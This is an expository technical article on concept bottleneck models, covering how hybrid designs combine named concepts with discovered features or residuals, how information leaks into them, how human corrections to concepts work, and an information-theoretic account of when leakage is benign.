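# Trade-offs between named concepts and discovered features in concept bottleneck models

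## Concept bottleneck models and the problem of missing concepts

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that reaches its answer in two stages. It first predicts a list of properties that people have named, such as "red wing" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the answer, such as the species of a bird, from those properties alone. A person can read the intermediate list, see where the network went wrong and correct it. But the list usually leaves something out, so many later models keep the named concepts and add unlabeled units that the network learns from the data. These units can restore accuracy, but they can also make the network rely less on the named concepts, and people may not be able to tell what the units stand for.

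### From photograph to species

Systems for recognising faces and animals used the two-stage idea as early as 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived it with a simple method in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They took an existing image classifier, resized one layer to have one unit per concept, and added a training term that penalises each unit for differing from its concept's label. One of their two test cases was CUB, a public collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, each labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes.

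The resulting model has two parts. A concept encoder, g, turns the photograph x into 112 numbers, ĉ = g(x), one per attribute. A label predictor, f, turns those numbers into a score for each species, ŷ = f(ĉ). In the bird model, f is a single linear layer, so the score for "cardinal" is a weighted sum of the 112 concept values. The concept layer is a bottleneck because f receives information about the photograph only through those values.

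Training uses two losses. The concept loss, L_C, measures the error in the predicted attributes, and the task loss, L_Y, measures the error in the predicted species. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. Independent training fits g to the attribute labels and separately fits f to predict species from the true attributes, so f receives g's imperfect predictions only at test time. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on g's outputs, so f can adjust to g's typical mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where λ sets the weight of the concept loss. On CUB, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of birds, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for an ordinary network. All three bottleneck models got only about 3% of the attributes wrong.

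The values that g passes to f can be soft or hard. A soft value is graded, such as a probability of 0.8 that the wing is red, or the logit behind it, which is the unbounded score that a sigmoid function converts into a probability. A hard value is the same prediction rounded to 1 or 0. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) applies the terms to whole models. In that paper, a "hard" model is trained independently and passes binary values, while a "soft" one is trained jointly and passes probabilities.

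### Correcting a concept

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value with one that a person supplies, then recomputes the answer. For example, a jointly trained model might give a bird with red wings a logit of −1.4 for "red wing" (a probability of about 0.2) and 0.8 for "black wing" (about 0.7). A person could correct these values before the answer is recomputed.

1. The person looks at the photograph and reports that the wing is red.
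2. That one answer settles the whole group of wing-colour attributes: "red wing" becomes true, and "black wing" and the other colours become false. The 112 attributes form 28 such groups.
3. The label predictor expects logits, and no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1 or 0. Koh and colleagues therefore set the "red wing" logit to the 95th percentile of its values over the training data, and the logits of the other colours to their 5th percentiles.
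4. The remaining attributes keep their predicted values.
5. The label predictor runs again on the edited list and produces new species scores. The encoder does not run again.

Percentiles are unnecessary for an independently trained model, because its label predictor was trained on ones and zeros and can take them directly. Experiments usually use the dataset's own labels in place of a person's corrections. In the other test case, grading arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, correcting two of ten concepts cut the typical error (the root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

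Corrections do not always help. When Koh and colleagues gave the concept loss too little weight in the knee model, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly raised the error. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call such a rise "intervention harm". On the birds, the independent model started with a worse score than the joint model, which came closest to an ordinary network's accuracy, but the independent model gained more from corrections.

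### When the list is complete, and why it seldom is

A list of concepts is complete if it contains all the information needed for the task. In information theory, this is written H(Y|C) = 0, where H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the answer Y for someone who knows the true value of every concept in C. For example, if two of four equally common bird species each have a unique combination of attributes and the other two share one, the concepts identify the species of half the birds and leave a fifty-fifty guess, or one bit of uncertainty, for the rest. H(Y|C) is therefore half a bit, and no predictor that sees only the true concepts can be right more than 75% of the time.

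Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses a slightly weaker condition, I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0, which means that once the concepts C are known, the input X adds almost no information about the answer Y. The identity H(Y|C) = I(Y;X|C) + H(Y|X,C) relates the two definitions. Its last term is the uncertainty that remains even when the input is known, so the definitions agree whenever the input determines the answer. They differ in cases like an x-ray grade on which two radiologists disagree, where some uncertainty would remain whichever concepts were listed.

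Real concept lists fall short partly because labelling takes so much work. CUB originally came with 312 attributes per photograph, or nearly 3.7 million judgements. A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, made each one, and some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous. In medicine, the annotators have to be specialists. Sinha and Zhang (2025) say in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that this human labour keeps the approach from scaling. Even existing labels may be unusable. The knee data had 18 clinical concepts, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays and so was too rare for the model to learn.

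The other reason is that nobody can list every relevant concept in advance, least of all for tasks that come up later. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on facts about the whole body that concepts describing the biopsy don't capture. Having a language model write the list takes less work, but Espinosa Zarlenga points out that models built this way still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks. The method also needs concepts that can be put into words and a large pretrained model that covers the field.

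### Leakage

In 2021, two groups found that models often perform adequately despite an incomplete list of concepts, because soft concept values carry more information than their labels account for. This extra information is called leakage.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) reduced the knee model to a single concept at a time. Such a model should do about as well as a predictor that receives the concept's true value. The jointly trained models did far better, with errors of 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictor. A number meant to represent one feature of one bone also contained information about the overall grade. Independent and sequential models had errors much closer to the predictor's, which suggested that joint training was the cause.

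Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that predicted concepts can carry information about the task even when the true concept labels carry none. They trained a model sequentially to tell odd from even handwritten digits using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and removed every four and five from the data. The true concept labels were then the same for all images, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. The encoder had never seen the odd-or-even labels, but the probability it gives to "is a four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. That distance differs between kinds of digit, and the label predictor can use the difference.

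In a second experiment, they tested a model with a missing concept. The task was to say whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, and the model had named concepts for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875 (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half). The jointly trained bottleneck model reached 0.999 because it had encoded the third concept in the two units meant to represent the others.

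Rounding the concept values removes much of this leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes artificial datasets whose concepts have no bearing on the answer, and reports high accuracy with soft (unrounded) values but accuracy near 0.5, the chance level, with hard (rounded) ones. Researchers disagree about whether rounding removes all of the leakage. Parisini and colleagues count hard models as free of leakage by definition, while Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can capture a good deal about simple images. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a more recent check, which is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain. The labels keep their frequencies and correlations but no longer describe their own images, so a model that still predicts well must be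 getting its information some other way.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective. The concept loss trains each unit to encode its concept but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole photograph and still have a low concept loss.

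*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C), which is how much the soft values Ĉ reduce uncertainty about the answer once the true labels C are known. This cannot exceed H(Y|C), which is zero when the concept list is complete, so leakage of this kind occurs only when the list is incomplete. Information about one concept can still end up in another concept's unit, as it did in the three-quantity experiment even when all three concepts had labels.

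### Giving the missing information a place of its own

When the concept list is incomplete, a designer can restrict each unit to its named concept and accept lower accuracy. Otherwise, the missing information must reach the label predictor somehow. If it can only pass through the named units, their values no longer mean what their labels suggest, and a person who overwrites "red wing" may also erase other information encoded in that unit.

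A hybrid model therefore predicts from both named concepts and a separate, unlabelled part. The unlabelled part may consist of discovered features, which are separate units learned without labels, or of a residual, a leftover vector that nobody tries to split into meaningful units, or of both. In 2020, Koh and colleagues suggested adding a direct channel from input to answer, but noted that this channel might also use information about wing colour, so correcting the "red wing" unit would change only part of what the model uses.

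Adding unlabelled units does not guarantee that they will capture only the missing concepts, either. Mahinpei and colleagues gave their three-quantity model one unlabelled unit for the missing concept. Across repeated runs, that unit did not reliably capture the concept, and it sometimes held information about the two concepts that already had units.

### Four meanings of capacity

Papers on hybrid models speak of the "capacity" of the unlabelled part and mean at least four things by it.

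The simplest is the number of units. For instance, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compares models that have 20 unlabelled units with models that have 500.

Capacity can also mean parameters, the adjustable weights going into and out of those units. One of Espinosa Zarlenga's bird models has 22 named units and 500 unlabelled units, all feeding a linear label predictor with 200 outputs. The predictor therefore has 4,400 weights for the named units and 100,000 for the unlabelled ones, not counting the encoder's weights.

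A hard yes-or-no unit carries at most one bit of information, and identifying one of 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits. A soft unit has no such limit, which is how two units could replace three in the experiment above.

Finally, the share of the prediction is how much of an output score comes from each part. One model may depend more on a single unlabelled unit than another does on 500, so a count of units or weights is weak evidence about what determines the answer.

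### The bird and animal datasets

Much of the evidence comes from CUB and from Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal with 85 attributes. Their concept lists are complete only because of how the images were labelled. To clean up CUB's noisy annotations, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least 10 species. AwA2 also assigns its attributes to whole classes. Each species therefore has its own fixed profile, and the true concepts identify it perfectly. A "corrected" value in these experiments describes the species and not necessarily the individual in the picture, which may be a female or a juvenile with different colouring. Koh and colleagues call their intervention results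 on CUB optimistic for this reason.

Researchers study missing concepts by removing some concepts from a dataset while keeping its images and classes the same. The usual incomplete version of CUB keeps a random quarter of the 28 attribute groups, which leaves 22 concepts about the bill, head, breast, wing shape and tail. The incomplete version of AwA2 keeps nine attributes: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. Marcou and colleagues measured how much information the shortened lists still contain by training a linear classifier on the true concept values. They compared this classifier with an ordinary network that takes only images as input.

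| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Accuracy from true concepts | Accuracy of ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 200 | 112 | 100% | 68.6% |
| CUB, incomplete | 200 | 22 | 84.9% | 64.8% |
| AwA2 | 50 | 85 | 100% | 92.9% |
| AwA2, incomplete | 50 | 9 | 76.2% | 92.5% |

The two incomplete versions pose different problems. On AwA2, the nine concepts identify the animal less often than the ordinary network does, even when all nine are correct, so the list limits the model's accuracy. On CUB, the 22 concepts, when all are correct, still beat the ordinary network by 20 points. A bottleneck model there loses accuracy partly because concepts are missing and partly because it cannot predict the remaining ones reliably enough from the photograph.

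## How a model is built to hold both named concepts and discovered features

The unlabelled part of a hybrid model may be a handful of yes-or-no units, one number per class, a long vector, or tens of thousands of features of which only a few are active at once. The basic training losses do not stop the model from relying entirely on this part for its predictions, and designs also differ in how they discourage that.

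### Extra units beside the named ones

The simplest design widens the concept layer. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, call it a Hybrid CBM and credit it to Mahinpei and colleagues. With k named concepts, the encoder produces k + γ numbers, and the label predictor reads all of them:

ŷ = f([ĉ, u])

The vector ĉ holds the k named values, and u holds the γ extra ones. The concept loss pulls each value in ĉ toward its label, while only the task loss trains u, so the extra units take whatever values help f choose the species. Neither loss matches extra units to properties one to one, so a unit may mix several properties, or several units may share one.

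Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, restrict each extra unit to a single bit. Their model has L latent units z, each 0 or 1, beside hard named concepts c. Training maximises

log p(c|x) + log E[p(y|c,z)]

The first term rewards correct concepts. The second averages the probability of the correct answer over the settings of z to which the encoder assigns high probability for this image. A sampled bit jumps between 0 and 1, so ordinary gradients cannot pass through it. Havasi and colleagues instead use the REINFORCE estimator, which makes settings of z more likely when they lead to good predictions. It works well when there are few latent units.

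The design also lets a user remove the unlabelled part at prediction time. A small extra network learns p(z|c), the distribution of the latent bits z given the named concepts c. The model then draws z from this distribution instead of from the image, so the prediction uses only information that the named concepts supply. Setting every latent bit to zero would not achieve this, because zero is itself an informative value.

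Havasi and colleagues point out that missing concepts are only one reason hard models lose accuracy. An ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately, so it may predict both fur and scales for the same animal. They therefore add a concept predictor that takes the concepts in order, basing each prediction on the image and the concepts already predicted. This recovers some of the lost information without any unlabelled units.

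Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, take their extra units from an earlier design called a self-explaining neural network. Such a network computes both its features and the weights on those features from the input. Sawada and Nakamura's model, CBM-AUC, does this for named and discovered units together:

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀc(x), where c(x) = [named units, discovered units]

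A standard linear label predictor gives "red wing" the same weight for "cardinal" in every photograph, but CBM-AUC lets that weight vary between photographs. A stability loss keeps the weights from changing much when the image features change slightly, so that they still explain the score.

Another loss makes the units retain information about the image. The original self-explaining network did this with a decoder that reconstructed the whole image, which required too much computation for large photographs. CBM-AUC instead uses a discriminator, a small network that receives concept values and image features and learns to detect whether they come from the same photograph. Using a discriminator and sharing layers between the features and their weights reduces the parameter count to about 40% of what a direct combination of the two designs would need. The bird model has 256 units, 112 named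 and 144 discovered. A driving model has 21 named units, such as "traffic light is green", and nine discovered ones.

### One number per class

Some designs add an unlabelled correction to each class's score. One is PCBM-h, from *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022), which starts from an already trained network. The network turns an image into an embedding e(x), a list of numbers that normally feeds its final layer. PCBM-h builds the hybrid in three steps.

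1. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and find the boundary that best separates the two groups of embeddings. The direction perpendicular to that boundary is the concept's vector, v. An image's value for the concept is ⟨e(x), v⟩ / ‖v‖², which measures how far its embedding extends in that direction.
2. They fit a sparse linear predictor g from these concept values to the class scores, and then freeze it.
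3. They fit a second linear predictor, r, from the whole embedding to the class scores. Training adjusts r alone to minimise the error of g(concept values) + r(e(x)).

The unlabelled part, r, is a residual, since it adds a single number to each class score and has no intermediate units to inspect. A user can drop r and recover exactly the concept-only model from before step 3.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also gives each class one unlabelled number. Its model, CREAM, uses a learned linear layer to divide the image features between the concepts and a side-channel. A small network then compresses the side-channel to one value per class. An expert supplies a graph of which concepts may influence which other concepts and which classes. In a clothing task, for example, "tops" can affect the score for "T-shirt" but not the score for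 "sneaker". Masks remove the connections that the graph doesn't allow and connect each side-channel value only to its own class.

In CREAM, the side-channel value for "T-shirt" can affect only the T-shirt score, so it is unlikely to correspond to a property that several garments share, such as having a collar. Although the side-channel has only one value per class, a large enough value can outweigh all the concepts and determine the answer, so the channel's small size alone does not keep it subordinate to them.

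### A vector for each concept

Concept embedding models give the extra capacity to the named concepts themselves. For each concept i, the model of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues computes two vectors from the image, one for the concept being true (ĉᵢ⁺) and one for its being false (ĉᵢ⁻). It also predicts a probability p̂ᵢ that the concept is true and mixes the vectors accordingly:

ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ)ĉᵢ⁻

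The label predictor receives the k mixed vectors, each m numbers long. If the model gives "red wing" a probability of 0.1, the mixture is one-tenth "true" vector and nine-tenths "false" vector. A person who says the wing is red sets p̂ᵢ to 1, so the label predictor receives only the "true" vector, ĉᵢ⁺, for that concept.

This design has no separate unlabelled part, but the "true" vector for "red wing" depends on the whole image, so it can differ between two red-winged birds. The difference might be a shade of red or something unrelated to wings, and it remains after the correction. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues intend this, because it lets the model keep information that the labels leave out while a person can still switch the concept on or off.

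Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, adapt the design to models that produce images. A list of concepts for faces might contain hair colour, eye colour and skin tone, but no practical list describes everything needed to draw a face. They therefore add one unlabelled vector, w₍ₖ₊₁₎, to the k concept vectors. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes it, this vector absorbs the information that the known concepts leave out. The training loss is

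L = L_task + αL_con + βL_orth

where L_con is the concept loss and L_orth is an orthogonality loss, the average absolute cosine similarity between the unlabelled vector and each concept vector. Cosine similarity is 1 or −1 when two vectors lie along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles, so the loss discourages the unlabelled vector from pointing in the same direction as a named one. The same layer works in three families of image generator: variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks and diffusion models.

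*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar arrangement to fill in missing amino acids in a protein. Its 718 concepts describe the whole protein, including its organism, molecular function and physical properties such as how strongly it repels water. Each concept has a single learned vector, which the model multiplies by the predicted concept value. The vector's direction is the same for every protein, so the named part passes on only one number per concept, unlike in a concept embedding model.

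A network trained with an orthogonality loss produces a separate unlabelled vector for each missing position. One linear layer takes the named and unlabelled vectors together and scores the possible amino acids. The named part is identical at every position in a protein, so any difference between the model's predictions at two positions must come from the unlabelled part. The model therefore needs the unlabelled vector however many concepts are added.

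### Correcting a concept and the residual together

In the hybrids described so far, when a person corrects a concept, the separate unlabelled part keeps its value. The correction may therefore change only part of what the model uses, as Koh and colleagues warned. Marcou and colleagues designed the Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model to update the concepts and the unlabelled part together.

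For each image, the model predicts a mean for every named logit z_c and every unlabelled logit z_r, as well as a covariance matrix Σ. The matrix describes how the errors in these predictions vary together. In block form, the joint distribution is

(z_c, z_r) ~ N( (μ_c, μ_r), [Σ_cc, Σ_cr; Σ_rc, Σ_rr] )

The model samples logits from this distribution, converts them to probabilities, then samples a 0 or 1 for each unit. Marcou and colleagues call the unlabelled units residual variables, but each is a separate yes-or-no unit, like Havasi and colleagues' latent bits.

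When a person corrects the concepts, the model replaces z_c with corrected logits z_c*. As in Koh and colleagues' method, these come from the 5th and 95th percentiles of the training predictions. The standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian then gives new values for the unlabelled logits:

new mean = μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c* − μ_c)

new covariance = Σ_rr − Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cr

Suppose a model predicts a logit for the concept "red wing" with mean −1.4 and variance 1.2, and a logit for one unlabelled unit with mean 0.5 and variance 1.0. Their covariance is 0.6. A person reports that the wing is red, which raises the concept's logit by 4.4, to 3.0. The unlabelled unit's mean rises by 0.6/1.2, or half, of that amount, from 0.5 to 2.7, and the corresponding probability rises from 0.62 to 0.94. The unit's variance falls from 1.0 to 0.7 because the correction removes some of the uncertainty about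 it. If the person corrects only some of the concepts, the same rule also shifts the named concepts they left alone.

The update depends on Σ_rc, the covariance that the model predicts for the particular image. If a named and an unlabelled unit rise and fall together across the dataset only because their means do, Σ_rc can be close to zero, and correcting the named unit leaves the unlabelled one almost unchanged. Marcou and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the size of the full covariance matrix. With 22 named units, the matrix has 903 distinct entries per image if there are 20 unlabelled units and 136,503 if there are 500.

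### Sparse autoencoders with reserved units

Hybrid classifiers usually start with named concepts and add unlabelled capacity, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts with unlabelled features. It takes the internal activation of a trained network, encodes it as a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, one per feature. Because the autoencoder is trained without labels, a concept a user cares about may have no feature of its own. In late 2025, several groups proposed reserving units for such concepts.

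Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, attach an autoencoder to GPT-2, a small language model, and reserve one slot for each kind of fact that a question can ask about, such as a person's birth city or employer. One version has six named slots and 10,000 free features, and another has 20 slots and 100,000 free features. Their training loss has five parts:

- a reconstruction loss, which measures the difference between the original and rebuilt activations
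- a sparsity loss, which penalises the total size of the feature values
- a binding loss, which rewards the correct slot for being the most active one
- an independence penalty, which is the sum of squared correlations between the named slots and the free features
- a value loss, which trains a separate predictor to produce the answer (the actual city, for example) from the named slots alone.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, begin with 65,536 features learned from a vision model. They score each feature on how closely it matches a concept in words and on how reliably changing it steers the output of a second model. They keep the 30,000 features with the highest combined scores and freeze them. They then add named units only for the concepts on the user's list that the remaining features don't already cover. The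 rebuilt activation is a sum:

v̂ = D_sae z + b + D_cb σ(c)

The first term comes from the discovered features z and the last from the named units c. D_sae and D_cb hold the learned directions for z and c, b is a constant, and σ keeps only the five largest values in c. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scores how well each concept's name fits each image, so people do not need to label any images.

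*Concept-SAE* (2025) also combines supervised units with unsupervised ones. Its labels show whether a concept is present and where it appears in the image.

Unlike the extra units in a hybrid classifier, the free features in these models are trained to help reconstruct the whole activation, including details irrelevant to the answer. The reconstruction is imperfect, and the difference between the original and rebuilt activations is called the residual. If later layers still receive the residual, the network uses three kinds of information: named concepts, discovered features and the residual.

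### Splitting one score into three terms

When the final layer is linear, an output score is a sum with one term for each unit. In their protein model, Ismail and colleagues find a concept's contribution by multiplying its value by its weight. The same calculation works for discovered features. For class y,

score(y) = Σ (weight × named concept) + Σ (weight × discovered feature) + residual(y)

The example below uses invented numbers for a photograph of a northern cardinal, a red bird with a pointed crest. The summer tanager is also red but has no crest. The list of concepts does not include the crest. Constant terms are zero.

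| Input | Value | Weight for cardinal | Contribution to cardinal | Weight for tanager | Contribution to tanager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wing | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Red breast | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Hooked bill | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| **Named concepts** | | | **2.6** | | **2.9** |
| Discovered feature A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Discovered feature B | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
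| **Discovered features** | | | **0.3** | | **0.3** |
| **Residual** | | | **0.7** | | **−0.4** |
| **Score** | | | **3.6** | | **2.8** |

The model correctly chooses the cardinal. One way to measure each part's share of the cardinal's score is to add up the sizes of the individual contributions, ignoring their signs. The named concepts then account for 3.4 of 5.0, or 68%, the discovered features for 18% and the residual for 14%. If positive and negative contributions cancel within each part first, the shares for the same model are 72%, 8% and 19%, so the discovered features' share falls by more than half.

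The residual can also decide the answer when it contributes only a small share of the score. Without it, the cardinal would score 2.9 and the tanager 3.2, so the model would choose the wrong bird. The named concepts contribute most of both scores but do little to separate the two species. The residual shifts the difference between the scores by 1.1 in the cardinal's favour.

Suppose a person now reports that the bill is not hooked, which changes that value from 0.5 to 0. The cardinal's score rises to 4.0 and the tanager's to 3.3, while the other contributions stay the same. In Marcou and colleagues' model, the discovered features could also change.

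This split requires a linear final layer. In CBM-AUC the products still add up to the score, but each photograph has its own weights. If the label predictor has hidden layers, the effect of one unit depends on the values of the others, so there is no single correct way to divide the score.

### Keeping the unlabelled part from taking over

A hybrid bird model could have one discovered unit per species, each active only for its own species. The task loss would then be close to zero whatever the weights on the named concepts, even if they were all zero. The concept loss could also be low, because it measures whether the named units are correct, not whether the answer depends on them. A model can therefore display an accurate list of concepts that has no influence on its answer. Designers have tried several ways of preventing this.

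PCBM-h fits the concept predictor and fixes it before training the residual, so the concept predictor has already accounted for as much of the answer as its sparse weights allow. The residual can still do more than supply missing concepts. It can strengthen, weaken or exactly cancel the contribution of any named concept, because the concept values and the residual are linear functions of the same embedding.

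The autoencoder designs learn the discovered features first. Kulkarni and colleagues freeze the features they keep before adding named units, because those features already match concepts and steer outputs well enough. Yang and colleagues train on reconstruction and sparsity alone, then add the other losses. When they skipped the first phase, the slots still matched their concepts almost as well, but the sparsity loss was about 13 times higher, so in their model the early phase mainly benefits the free features. *Concept-SAE* uses staged training to stop named concepts from leaking into the free units.

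**Dropout.** During training, CREAM switches off its entire side-channel with probability p. On average, the task loss becomes

(1 − p) × loss with the side-channel + p × loss without it

The second term is large when the concepts alone do not predict the label well, so training pushes the model to use them even when the side-channel would be enough. A user can also switch off the side-channel after training, since the label predictor has also been trained to work without it.

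Concept embedding models use a related method called RandInt, which randomly replaces predicted concept probabilities with the true values during training. When the wing is red and the prediction has been replaced, the task loss adjusts only the "true" vector for "red wing". This prepares the model for corrections, but it does not remove the additional information in the vector.

**Training on corrected concepts.** Marcou and colleagues add an intervention loss, which is the task error after all the named concepts have received their true values and the unlabelled units have shifted to match:

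L_int = E[ℓ(f([c, r*]), y)]

Here r* is the updated unlabelled part and ℓ is the error on the answer. True concepts are more reliable than predicted ones, so the label predictor can reduce this loss by giving them more weight. The unlabelled part can still take over, because the loss would also be small if that part identified every species on its own. In Marcou and colleagues' intervention experiments, the term made the most difference when the model had many unlabelled units.

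**Independence penalties.** An orthogonality loss pushes two vectors towards right angles, but vectors at right angles can still contain the same information. If the vector for "red wing" is (s, 0) and the unlabelled vector is (0, s), where s varies from bird to bird, the penalty is zero even though either vector can be computed from the other. Penalising correlation, as AlignSAE does, would detect this dependence but can miss nonlinear relationships. Ismail and colleagues say that the orthogonality loss in their protein model encourages the two parts to separate but does not guarantee it.

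Too strong a penalty causes a different problem, because real properties are often related. Yang and colleagues give the example of a person's employer and the city where they work. If only the employer has a named slot, a free feature that represents the city accurately will correlate with that slot, and the penalty will push the feature away from its natural meaning. Marcou and colleagues' design needs unlabelled units that are related to the concepts without repeating them, because an independent unit would not respond to corrections. The penalty can still be useful. When Yang and colleagues removed it, most examples still activated the right slot, but attempts to change the answer through the slots nearly always failed.

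**Sparsity and narrow channels.** Limiting the number of active units restricts how much information the unlabelled part can carry, but the limit has to be tight because eight binary units are enough to tell 200 bird species apart. Marcou and colleagues use 20 such units by default, which allows more than a million combinations. CBM-AUC sets half of its 144 discovered bird units to zero for each image, leaving 72 with graded values. In Kulkarni and colleagues' model, the five-unit limit applies to the named concepts, and the discovered features have a separate sparsity limit.

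Sparsity may make individual features easier to examine, but it does not determine how much of the answer comes from them. Penalising the size of the unlabelled contribution would be a more direct way to limit it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose this as future work because they expect that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient for the task.

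## What information theory says about the division

Information theory measures how much information about the target a list of named concepts leaves out, which is also the most that unlabelled features can usefully add. This amount depends only on the data, but how much a trained model relies on the concepts and how much on the unlabelled features can vary. Two models with identical accuracy can therefore respond in opposite ways when a person corrects a concept.

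### How much the concepts leave out

The mutual information between two quantities is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer Y without any other information, and H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains given the concepts C. The conditional mutual information, used earlier to test completeness, is I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C).

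Suppose that the input determines the concepts, as a clear photograph settles whether a wing is red. Someone who has the photograph then learns nothing more from the list, so H(Y|X,C) = H(Y|X). Adding the two quantities gives

I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) + H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The last expression is I(Y;X), so

I(Y;X) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;X|C)

In the earlier example of four equally common species, two of which share a concept profile, a photograph that identifies the species carries two bits of information about it. The concepts supply one and a half bits, and the remaining half bit is I(Y;X|C).

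A strict bottleneck, which passes on only the true concepts C, loses I(Y;X|C), the information about the target Y that the input X carries beyond those concepts. An unlabelled part R can supply at most this much, because R is computed from X and processing cannot add information, so I(Y;R|C) ≤ I(Y;X|C). No similar limit stops R from repeating information the concepts already provide.

If the input does not determine the concepts, the left-hand side gains a term, I(Y;C|X), which is the information about Y that the true concepts add to the input. This can happen with CUB, whose cleaned labels describe the species even when a branch hides the bird's legs. Correcting a concept can then add information that no network could get from the photograph.

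### One named bit and one missing bit

Suppose a model must identify a bird's species from a photograph, where the species Y = (C, U) is a pair of independent fair bits. C is a named concept, such as whether the wing is red. U is a property missing from the list of named concepts, such as whether the bird has a crest. The photograph shows both, and each of the four combinations is a different species.

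| Inputs to the label predictor | Bits about the answer | Best accuracy | Must the answer depend on the named concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50% | Yes |
| C and one free bit, U | 2 | 100% | Yes |
| C and two free bits, copies of C and U | 2 | 100% | No |

With C alone, the model has to guess U. Adding one free bit restores full accuracy, but the model still needs C because a single bit can separate only two groups of species. With two free bits, the label predictor can identify the species from those bits alone and give C a weight of zero. The concept and task losses do not show whether this has happened, as in the bird model with one discovered unit per species, so the answer's dependence on C must be measured separately.

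### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga uses this decomposition to argue that some leakage is desirable. When the concept list is incomplete, an accurate model must use I(Y;X|C), the information about the label that the input provides beyond the concepts, and a faithful copy of the concepts doesn't contain it. User studies suggest that people are reluctant to give up accuracy for interpretability. On this view, designers should control where the extra information goes instead of trying to remove it.

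Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. For a hybrid model with predicted concepts Ĉ and an unlabelled part R, they are:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)
- **Localisation:** I(Y;Ĉᵢ|R,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

The subscript −i means every concept except the i-th. Sufficiency requires the unlabelled part to contain all the information about the answer that the true concepts lack. Localisation requires each predicted concept to contribute as much new information as its true counterpart would. The general definition also covers concept embeddings, by dividing each embedding into one component that a correction overwrites and one that it leaves unchanged.

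In the two-bit example, a single free bit equal to U meets both conditions. Two free bits that copy C and U are sufficient but not localised. Once the label predictor has the copy of C, the named unit adds no information about the label, even though the true concept on its own provides one bit.

Training can target sufficiency through the intervention loss, the task error with every named concept corrected. If the error is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, then the lowest value that any label predictor can reach is

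H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The data fix the first term on the right, so reducing the loss means increasing I(Y;R|C). Espinosa Zarlenga's proof assumes that a correction overwrites only the concept values and that the label predictor is flexible enough to reach this minimum.

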